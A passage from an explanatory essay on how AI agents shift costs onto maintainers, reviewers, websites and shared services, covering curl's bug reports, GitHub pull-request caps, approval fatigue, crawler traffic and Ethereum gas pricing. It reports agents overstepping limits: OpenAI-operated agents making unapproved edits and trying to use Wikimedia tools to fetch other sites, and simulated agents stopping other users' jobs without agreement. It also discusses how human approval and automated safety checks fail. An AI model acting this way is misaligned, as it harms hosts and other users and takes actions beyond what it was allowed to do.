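In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%.

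Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by "weak links", the stages that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that finished software Y depends equally on code X and human effort H:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%, because human effort then limits output.

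This study also shows a bottleneck, but it provides less evidence of displacement than the company's experience does. Demirer and colleagues did not observe token budgets or reviewers' hours. In a bottleneck, the extra code waits and possibly nobody ever reads it, whereas displacement requires extra work from someone whose time the budget does not count. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little. The number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not grow in any of them.

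### curl's bug reports

Volunteers cannot easily hire more reviewers or buy AI tools to do the reviewing. curl, a program and software library for transferring data over networks, has roughly 30 billion installations. Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full time, but most of the other people who handle its security reports don't. From 2019 the project paid bounties for reports of flaws that an attacker could exploit. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them.

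That month, in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Three or four of the seven people on the security team worked on each report, each spending half an hour to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or $90 to $720 at the dollar a minute assumed in the bug example. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some team members had only three hours a week for curl.

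Many of these reports displaced work onto curl's volunteers. In one that Stenberg analyzes in the slides, the function described as faulty did not exist and the crash had never happened. The sender could have found this out by building curl and running the supposed attack, which would have taken a few minutes and a little computing, but the volunteers did the checking instead. Stenberg thinks many senders sincerely believed they were helping.

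The curl project tried several defences. According to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, it added a question about AI use to its submission form. The question stopped helping after the first few reports, because senders no longer owned up. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

People also suggested that curl charge a fee to submit a report and refund it if the report was proper, which would apply the deposit-refund idea to maintainers' time. Stenberg thought a fee was too hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the site that handled its reports, had a way to collect one. Curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

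The false reports largely stopped that spring, but the work increased. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16% and said reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By May, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), more than one report was arriving each day. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 recorded about ten a day in one week of that month. Ending the bounty may have helped to stop the false reports, but AI tools were improving in the same months, so the two effects are hard to separate.

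A correct report takes longer to handle than an invented one. Someone has to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. Stenberg's slides put the work at "hours to days per issue". Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and in May he was working more than ever.

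Only part of the work these newer reports create is shifted from reporters to maintainers. Someone who knows curl has to judge whether a flaw matters, and fixing a real one benefits everyone who uses the software. The burden is heavy because a few people do the work that protects billions of installations. But in *ignore the slop* (2026) Stenberg calls the reports "much too wordy", and the slides describe them as rarely containing fixes. A reporter's agent could shorten a report or draft a fix using few tokens.

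curl cannot simply discard reports written with AI, because some describe real dangers to its users. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg adds that if curl refused to register a true vulnerability, someone else could register it through an appeals process. Since 26 October the project has required reporters to file low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help. Stenberg expects this to spread the work among more people, not to reduce it. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix is out.

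When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the poll does not establish how widespread the problem is. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar warning from writers for the ACM, a computing society, who add that many of the projects lack reliable funding.

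### Limits on contributions

In February 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from chosen collaborators (*new repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Both settings also block useful contributions from strangers.

In June, GitHub added a more selective tool that lets a project cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once (*limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Anyone who reaches the cap has to close one or get it merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub let organisations set the cap for all their projects at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

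The cap on open pull requests puts the burden on the initiator, because a pull request opened by an agent counts towards the limit of the user who runs the agent. It also gives contributors a reason to finish one change properly before starting the next. curl cut its limit to two in October, after a steep rise in pull requests made with AI. Stenberg suspects that some senders did not understand what they had submitted. Maintainers of GRASS, a geographic information system, discussed the cap in August after seeing more pull requests. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told them they could set it anywhere from 1 to 1,000.

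Maintainers quoted by GitHub like the feature. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, said the feature had made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs, said enthusiastic users previously submitted many pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews. GitHub selected these quotations for an announcement of its own product, and neither maintainer gave figures for the time saved.

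The cap applies to each person, so 500 newcomers could open 1,000 pull requests in a project with a limit of two. Drafts do not count toward the cap. Pull requests in other projects do not count either, so one person can send a single pull request to each of several hundred projects without reaching any limit. GitHub says it is exploring controls for this, and it is developing similar caps on issues, which people use to report bugs.

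### Approving without reading

The person who runs an agent also reviews its work. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and each request uses a few of the agent's tokens and some of the user's attention. If a session has 100 requests and each takes six seconds to read and answer, the user spends ten minutes on them, which is worth $10 at a dollar a minute. Six seconds is also too little time to understand a complicated command.

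Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't mean that people have stopped reading. In an experiment that gives better evidence, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

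The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. But users seem to ignore requests in ordinary work too. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a request, and Anthropic considers nearly all of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

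*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not explain what the command would do to the files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote beforehand stopped less overreach than approving each action did, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach. From their own 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.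 An agent that learned its permissions from a tired user's approvals would ask for approval less and less often.

Asking fewer, more meaningful questions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' tastes rather than dangers they spotted, but they suggest that people read plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of whole plans among the ways to reduce fatigue, and notes that most requests in current products show only the raw command.

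Anthropic's automatic check, a model that examines each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The check uses extra tokens, which Anthropic no longer charges to subscribers. This reverses displacement by using a counted resource to save an uncounted one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### AI reviewers, better reports and invited agents

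AI reviewers can also take over some of the work of checking code. They are cheap and always available, and the company that He and colleagues studied came to depend on them. But review bots wrote about half of all comments on the company's pull requests, and someone still has to read those comments or decide to ignore them.

Another risk is that people check too little once they trust a machine. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with reviewers checking drafts that contained figures. Some were told that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when reviewers knew the true rate. The misinformed group saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of cases. At 600 minutes to deal with each one, these errors added an average of 135 minutes per draft. The reviewers' instructions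 specified these times, and the reviewers were probably simulated, so the result illustrates the time trade-off of misplaced trust more than it shows how people behave.

Better reports move work from maintainers back to the sender. A commenter on *The pressure* suggested that curl adopt rules like the Linux kernel's for bugs found with AI, asking reporters for a short summary, a proposed fix and no speculation about consequences. An agent can do this with its own tokens before anyone else reads the report. However, a project can enforce a report's length more easily than its accuracy.

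Some maintainers invite agents in. At the end of October 2026 curl joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. A single email on 5 November listed 45 of them. Stenberg released the reports to the team over several days to soften the impact, and gave the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
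| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw the report warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so Stenberg judged them to be high quality, though he thought they far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. The count of vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for what qualifies as one.

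Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing. Many were faults that no user had run into. Stenberg was glad of the help but said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. An invitation shows that the maintainers agreed to the work, but they learn how much work it is only after the email arrives.

### Ways to meter human time

A budget that includes reviewers needs some measure of what they do. The obvious candidates all have weaknesses:

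| Measure | What it misses | How to make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of review | Whether the reviewer was paying attention | Approve without reading |
| Open pull requests per person | The size and difficulty of each one | Send fewer, larger ones, or use several accounts |
| Length of the queue | Work on items that have already left it | Close or approve items unread |
| Share of planted faults caught | Faults unlike the planted ones | Look only for the familiar kinds |

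Minutes measure the burden on reviewers most closely and convert easily into money, but they are awkward to record. A timer that runs while a page is open also counts breaks, and volunteers may resent filling in timesheets for someone else's agent. Charging an agent for each minute rewards it for writing clearer changes, but also for making a change look so convincing that the reviewer stops checking.

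Open pull requests are much easier to count than reviewers' time, so GitHub can enforce a cap on them automatically. But someone limited to two open pull requests can put more into each, as Charlottesville households packed more rubbish into each bag when every bag needed a paid sticker. Curbing this would take a second limit, on the number of changed lines, though a short change can be harder to check than a long one.

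The length of the queue shows when reviewers are falling behind, whoever sent the work. It is better as a warning than as a charge to a contributor, because no single contributor controls it. A short queue can also be misleading. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests merged hardly changed, so the number waiting could have stayed modest even as people did less review. GitHub also plans to let maintainers archive pull requests, which would hide them from the main list and lower any count taken from it, even if nobody had reviewed them.

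Planted errors measure attention more directly, as in Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command. A company could occasionally slip an error into a change and record whether the reviewer finds it. This also takes up reviewers' time, and *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers seem better at finding errors than they are.

A company that wants to stop reviewing some kind of task can audit a sample of past work. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q audits without an error, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If q is 1%, that means about 300 error-free audits. At five minutes each, they would take 25 hours of a reviewer's time, which the company would recover after skipping 300 five-minute reviews.

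## Public websites, package registries and other shared services

Maintainers can see the pull requests that agents send, but people who run websites or package registries often notice an agent's requests only when their servers slow down. Package registries are the public stores from which software projects download the components they depend on. The operators of these services pay for the machines, bandwidth and staff, and almost none of that cost counts against the agent's budget.

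### What a request costs each side

Suppose an agent needs one number from each of 10,000 web pages of about 2,000 tokens. Reading them all would cost $160 at Claude Fable 5.2's input rate. An agent that can run code would instead write a short program to download the pages and pick out the numbers. If the program is 200 tokens long, writing it costs 0.8 cents, however many pages it downloads.

Writing the program is sensible, and it sends the host no more requests than reading the pages would. But an operator facing a $160 bill might have settled for a sample of 100 pages, and has no reason to when the job costs 0.8 cents. The program may also download all 10,000 pages again each time the agent corrects a mistake in it, because the agent saved a few tokens by leaving out the line or two of code that would keep a copy.

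Such repetition is common. Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that much of the traffic from well-behaved bots (automated visitors) consists of billions of repeat requests for pages that have not changed. They write for Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for more than a fifth of the web.

The cost of a request to the host depends largely on whether the host has a copy of the page ready. Large sites keep copies of popular pages in caches, which are servers close to their readers, and can send one out for almost nothing. A request for a page that nobody has read lately goes to the main data centre, which is slower and more expensive. People mostly read popular pages, but crawlers, which are programs that work through a site page by page, also request the obscure ones.

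The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, found that bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). These figures imply that, per page view, bots generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as people did. The ratio is rough, because the 65% also includes bots that use routes other than ordinary page views.

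Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), who work for the foundation, wrote in *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects* that bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting images for AI models. People can overload the caches too. Slides that Wikimedia presented at the IETF, an internet standards body, include the spike of 8 May 2025, when Pope Leo XIV was elected. Readers rushed to an article that editors kept changing, so the stored copies kept going out of date. News events pass, but the slides describe the disruption from bots as constant.

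Coding agents can put a similar load on package registries. Automated tests often run on a fresh machine that downloads every package again. If a project uses 500 packages and an agent tests it 20 times this way, the registry serves 10,000 downloads. Reusing saved copies would reduce that to 500. The agent uses the same number of tokens either way.

In September 2025 the organisations behind several package registries, including PyPI for Python, Maven Central for Java and crates.io for Rust, published a joint statement, *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*. They wrote that a few organisations pay for the registries while most of the companies that download on a huge scale contribute nothing, and that AI was adding to wasteful automated use. They proposed, among other things, keeping access open for individuals and offering separate tiers to the heaviest users. Companies' automated builds were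 straining the registries long before AI agents existed, so agents cause only part of the strain.

### Training crawlers and agents

Most of the load that hosts have measured came from crawlers that gather text and images to train AI models, not from agents working on a user's task. A training crawler has no token budget, so it isn't saving tokens by using someone else's bandwidth. Its operator just doesn't pay the host. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that training crawlers still accounted for most of the load (*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*).

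The network company Akamai (2026) also found that training crawlers were the largest group of AI bots it saw in 2025. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, the security company HUMAN Security attributed 68% of that year's AI-driven traffic to training crawlers, 32% to programs that collect pages for immediate use, and 1.7% to agents that click and type as a person would.

The newest breakdown comes from Cloudflare's data for July to September 2026, which TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compares with the same months of 2025:

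| Purpose of the request | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| Several purposes at once | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Fetching a page for a user | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Training crawlers therefore made about 13 requests for every one that a user's action triggered, though some of the mixed-purpose requests probably served users as well. The categories are unstable. Cloudflare relabelled the data twice in three months, and the second change halved the share it had given to search in August. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training had grown from 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. In the relabelled data, training was already at about 33% in the second quarter of 2025, so the rise was less steep.

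The table covers only crawlers that Cloudflare has verified. It can miss an agent that operates an ordinary browser on its user's computer, because the agent's visits can look like a person's. Traffic from such agents is growing fastest. Fortune (2026) cites HUMAN Security's finding that it rose by 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold, from a very small base. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports a further 27% rise in August.

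Headlines have conflated agents with other bots. Cloudflare's chief strategy officer told Semafor that more than half of the company's web requests now come from agents. The underlying figure, 57.5% in June 2026 according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, counts all automated visitors. It also covers only requests for web pages, not total bandwidth, apps or streaming, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, has said that "bot", "crawler" and "agent" all mean the same thing, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*, but the differences matter to a host deciding whom to charge.

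### When agents strain a host

In October 2026 Wikimedia reported that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search a free database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) adds that this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May. During the outage, half of all outside queries timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia's staff, whose pay comes largely from donations, then had to work out who had sent the requests.

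Some of the agents also tried to use Wikimedia's public tools to fetch data from other websites, according to *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Their attempts through Etherpad, a shared notepad, failed. Wikimedia suspects that several edits to a citation tool's settings had the same aim. Wikimedia allows bots to edit if their owners disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval in this case. In *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, Holt (2026) quotes the foundation as saying it is "deeply concerned" about the effect of such agents on platforms like its own.

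Wikimedia calls the traffic one possible cause of the outage, so agents may have done less damage in May than the request counts suggest. The agents may not have been trying to save tokens. The requests did not count against their budgets, so the budgets would have given them no reason to stop.

### Twenty times a person's traffic?

People who write about agents often repeat the claim that one query to an agent can cause 20 times as much web traffic as a person would. The claim appears in a paper by Pattison and colleagues, who write that they "have heard from platforms" that this may happen, but name no platform and give no data. The figure is hearsay, though they had little reason to inflate it because it counts against their argument for letting agents onto websites.

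Prince has given a much larger ratio, 1,000 to one. In March 2026 he said that an agent might visit 5,000 sites for a task that a person would do by visiting five, according to TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says*. His figures are an illustration with no measurement behind them, and Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots.

Even a careful measurement would depend on what it counted. In an invented example, a person opens three pages, and for each one the browser loads 70 files, including images and scripts, totaling 2 MB. An agent opens 60 pages and downloads only the text, 0.1 MB per page. One of the person's pages and half of the agent's are not in the cache.

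| | Person | Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages opened | 3 | 60 | 20 |
| Files requested | 210 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Data sent | 6 MB | 6 MB | 1 |
| Pages the main data centre must supply | 1 | 30 | 30 |

Depending on how it is measured, the agent causes 20 times the traffic, the same amount, or less than a third of it. If it used a full browser and loaded the images too, it would request 4,200 files and the first three ratios would all be 20. A host that pays for bandwidth and a host that runs a slow database could describe the same agent accurately and disagree about whether it is a problem.

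### Sharing test servers and other limited resources

Coding agents also depend on code-hosting sites and on the servers that test each change. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a February 2026 projection that Claude Code alone would write more than 20% of public commits on GitHub by the end of the year. A commit uses little storage, but it can set off a full run of a project's tests. GitHub lets public projects use its standard test machines for free, so GitHub pays for any extra tests an agent runs on those machines.

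The test servers at the company whose pull requests grew 3.1 times would have had about three times as much work if every pull request had triggered the same tests. This estimate relies on counts of code changes, which are a poor guide to server time. Nobody will notice a threefold rise if a project's tests take ten seconds, but the team will soon be waiting for servers if they take two hours.

Paliskara and colleagues simulated such a queue and three other shared resources. In each of their 77 scenarios, several users wanted more than the resource could provide. Either one agent acted for all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table shows the results for two Anthropic models. For the first two resources, the score is the share of the best achievable value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time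 while the clinic also rebooked the routine patient they displaced.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Test servers before a software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
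| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The message about that request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs it arrived too late to act on.

Greed explains little of this. With the token budget, many agents never started or changed a job. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% did so in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen model stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

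The strict token cap in this simulation limited total use but did not ensure that the most valuable jobs got the tokens. The same happened with the test servers. Teams merged the more valuable change first in only 19–49% of pairs, compared with 97–100% for the single agent. When a lead agent set the priorities and told the team which change to drop, the teams reached 97% of the best value, more than the single agent did, though this result comes from only five runs per scenario.

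Instructions also helped in the clinic. After Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's teams succeeded in 95.3% of cases. So separate agents do worse by default, but clear instructions can more than close the gap.

Agents on a public website usually cannot message one another. When Paliskara and colleagues tested teams without messages, those sharing the token budget achieved 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, silent teams did as well as teams that could talk, or better, for four of the five models, because every agent could read the same patient notes and calendar. This suggests that a host could help visiting agents share its service by publishing how busy it is and whose requests come first. The host is also the natural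 place for a meter, since it is often the only party that sees all of the requests.

### Limits and charges at the host's end

The simplest meter is a rate limit, which caps how many requests one visitor may send in a given time. At 60 requests a minute, the program from the earlier example would need nearly three hours to download its 10,000 pages. The limit stops a careless agent from overwhelming a small site. But waiting uses no tokens, so the agent's budget gives it no reason to download fewer pages.

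Sites usually tell visitors apart by network address, which makes request limits unfair and easy to evade. An operator who spreads 10,000 page requests over 1,000 addresses makes only ten from each and stays under the limit. The same limit may lock out thousands of students who share one university address. When a site limits requests, a stored page also counts the same as a slow database search. A host can fix that by limiting processing time instead, but this takes more work to measure.

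Proof-of-work checks make a visitor's browser do some computing on each visit before the page loads. The browser must find a number that, when combined with a code from the site and put through a scrambling function, gives a result starting with several zeros. It can only find one by trial and error, but the site can check the answer in a single step. If the result must start with four zeros in hexadecimal, which has 16 digits, the search takes about 16⁴ = 65,536 tries. Many open-source projects use Anubis, a free tool that works this way.

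A recent laptop solves such a puzzle in a moment, while an old phone may take several seconds, and people whose browsers block scripts can't get in at all. The puzzles cost a large crawler little. If each takes a second on a small machine rented at 0.6 cents a minute, a million pages cost about $100, or less if the site lets a visitor who has passed once keep browsing. The host earns nothing from the check, which probably helps mostly by turning away simple programs that cannot run scripts. A token budget does not count the work, because the agent's machine does it without the model writing or reading anything.

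With payment per crawl, the crawler's operator pays the host. ByteByteGo's *How Cloudflare Is Making AI Pay for Content* describes Cloudflare's version, in which a site can let a crawler in, block it or charge it a flat price per request, and Cloudflare collects the payment. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per request, the 10,000-page program would cost $10 on top of its 0.8 cents of tokens, and running it again would cost another $10. That would give an operator who budgets in dollars a reason to keep a copy of the pages, but not one who budgets only in tokens.

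So far, many bots ignore requests for payment. Cloudflare has said that sites on its network send more than a billion "Payment Required" replies a day and that these "too often go unheard", partly because programs have no standard way to pay. Cloudflare supports a protocol, x402, that would provide one. Its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) announced further tools for charging visitors in September, and Semafor describes a marketplace in which a site sets its lowest price and a crawler sets its highest bid.

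Charging may also shut out hobbyists and university archives that can't pay, and a person's agent may have to pay for a page that the person could read free. A flat price has the same weakness as Copilot's premium requests, since a page from the cache costs as much as one that the main data centre has to build. A crawler operator who doesn't want to pay can disguise the crawler as a browser. The operator can also copy the page from a site that doesn't charge, which moves the load to a host with weaker defences.

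All of these measures work better if the host knows who is making each request. By default, bots identify themselves by name, and anyone can use any name. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years*, found that the largest "AI crawler" on his site was a program searching for passwords and keys under a nonprofit's name. Sites can also list the pages that bots should avoid, but compliance is voluntary. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified page-fetching agents on European sites reached pages that were off limits, according to PPC Land (2026), which cites figures from TollBit, a company that sells content licences.

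A newer method has the bot sign each request with a secret key, so that the site can check the signature against a published key. This helps honest operators, because a site can raise their limit or bill them instead of blocking them. Signing would also let a host charge the initiator, which it can't do while the initiator is anonymous. Operators who want to stay hidden won't sign, so hosts still have to recognise them by their behaviour. In IBM's *Cloudflare wants to save the internet from the risks of “zero-click” content*, a Cloudflare representative says the tools such operators use leave patterns the company can detect across the many sites on its network. A small site gets too little traffic to do the same.

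Pattison and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that sites will block agents acting for real users. They propose that agents identify themselves and the users who authorised them. Where a person could read a page anonymously, the agent would only have to identify itself as authorised, without naming the user. Sites could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, which include server load. A site could refuse an agent that sends thousands of needless requests, but not merely to protect its advertising.

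Some hosts have sued instead. In 2000 a US court ordered an auction-comparison service to stop crawling eBay, where its requests made up about 1.5% of daily traffic. Such cases are rare because the host has to prove harm, and Techdirt points out that lawsuits are not practical for open-source projects.

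## Ethereum gas: from one unit to several

Ethereum is a computing network that anyone can pay to use. It charges for each operation a user's program performs, and all the charges are in one unit, called gas. Attackers have exploited operations that cost too little gas, and Ethereum's developers have repeatedly had to correct the prices. They are now adding a second meter and may later add more prices.

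### A price for every operation

Ethereum works as one shared computer. Its users send transactions, which move money or run small programs called smart contracts. Independently run machines, called nodes, process the transactions in batches called blocks, about one every 12 seconds. Every node carries out the same operations and keeps the results, so users don't have to trust any single node.

A fixed table lists the gas for each operation. *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) calculates the gas for a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and saves the answer. Loading three numbers takes 3 gas each, the multiplication takes 5, and saving to an empty storage slot takes 20,000. Every transaction also has a base charge of 21,000, so the total is 41,014 gas. The sender pays a fee for each unit of gas, and the fee rises and falls with demand. Each block also has a gas limit, meant to keep the work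 small enough for nodes to finish in time.

The table is a set of exchange rates that convert processor time, disk reads and permanent storage into one unit, like the dollar a minute for the reviewer in the bug example. If the rate for a resource is far too low, that resource is almost unmetered.

### Disk work for a few cents

On 22 September 2016 an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that repeatedly ran EXTCODESIZE, an operation that looks up the size of another contract's code. Each call cost 20 gas, only four times as much as a multiplication, although a node might have to fetch the code from disk. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016), written the same day, put the work at about 50,000 disk fetches per transaction. Some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check, and the network produced blocks two to three times more slowly.

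At 20 gas each, 50,000 lookups use a million gas. According to Perez and Livshits, about 1,500 lookups cost less than a cent at the time, so the 50,000 in one such transaction cost the attacker at most about 33 cents. Every node on the network had to do the disk work. The gas count was correct throughout, so the attacker was not tampering with the meter.

The quickest defence was to lower the limit on all gas. Buterin advised block producers to cut it to about a third, or 1.5 million gas. In October, during another attack, the Ethereum Foundation (2016), which supports the network's development, recommended 500,000. A lower limit contains the damage, but it also shuts out legitimate transactions that barely use the disk.

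The lasting fix was Ethereum Improvement Proposal 150 (EIP-150), a change to the network's rules that raised the gas required for each lookup from 20 to 700. The same 50,000 lookups would then need 35 million gas, several times the limit for a block.

EIP-150 also set a price for SUICIDE, an operation that had been free. SUICIDE deleted a contract and sent its remaining money to any address, creating an account there if none existed. An attacker had used it to fill the nodes' memory with empty accounts. EIP-150 charged 5,000 gas for the operation, plus the normal price of a new account when it created one. Higher prices could not remove the existing empty accounts, so the Foundation announced a second change to clear them out.

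### Searching for underpriced programs

EIP-150 fixed the operations that attackers had already found. To look for others, Perez and Livshits re-ran about ten weeks of transactions from 2018 and timed each instruction. Division took about five times as long as multiplication for the same gas. In a separate sample of whole transactions, gas had a correlation of 0.91 with new storage but only 0.51 with processor time. The link with processor time is loose enough to allow programs that use little gas but run slowly, though a correlation of 0.51 is too strong to call almost absent, as they do.

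A fixed price also cannot suit an operation whose running time varies. Large test contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the operating system already had their data in memory.

Perez and Livshits then used a genetic algorithm to search for the programs that ran slowest per unit of gas. The algorithm started with random programs, biased towards instructions that had been slow in the pair's timings. It made each new generation by combining and altering programs, favouring those that did worst on a chosen measure.

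Typical transactions ran at about 20 million gas a second on the test machine. The first generation of programs ran at 1.25 million. At generation 243, a block of 9.9 million gas took 93 seconds, or about 107,000 gas a second, nearly 190 times slower than normal. Seven more blocks would have arrived in that time. Perez and Livshits estimated that, at late-2019 gas prices, spending about 74 cents per block would be enough to stop ordinary machines from keeping up.

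That estimate depends on the test machine, which had four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. On a faster server, one of the main node programs finished the malicious transactions in 18 seconds instead of 47, and nobody had good data on what hardware most nodes used. Even so, Ethereum's developers tested a fix within four days of the report. Their improved version of Geth, the most widely used node program, read stored data more efficiently, which cut the time from 76 seconds to 3 without changing the operation's price in gas.

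Neither remedy lasts, because the stored data keeps growing and takes longer to search. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1884* tracked the ratio of a storage read's time to its gas. EIP-150 lowered this ratio from about 67 to 23, but it later rose to about 150. *EIP-1884* proposed raising the gas charge for a read further and warned that it might need raising again.

A later draft, *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes*, proposed raising gas costs again, by about three times, for operations that read accounts and storage. It supports this by quoting Perez and Livshits on transactions that took 20 to 80 seconds. Those transactions came from the 2016 attack, before the earlier increase, so they don't show that the increase was too small. The genetic search is better evidence because it found slow programs after that increase.

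### Adding meters, then prices

Developers can correct a bad exchange rate, or they can stop converting everything into one unit. The second option involves metering, which records a transaction's resource use in one or more counters, and pricing, which sets the fee for each unit counted. A system can have several counters and still charge one price.

| Rules | Meters | Prices | Position in December 2026 |
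|---|---|---|---|
| EIP-1559 | One, for all gas | One | In use |
| EIP-8037 | Two, for new permanent data and everything else | One | On test networks |
| EIP-7999 | Three, for execution, data sent and new permanent data | Three | Proposed |

EIP-1559 sets a target for gas use at half the block limit. The fee rises after a block that exceeds the target and falls after one below it, by at most 12.5% each time. The same fee applies to execution, meaning computation and reading existing data, and to the creation of new permanent data, which Ethereum's developers call state.

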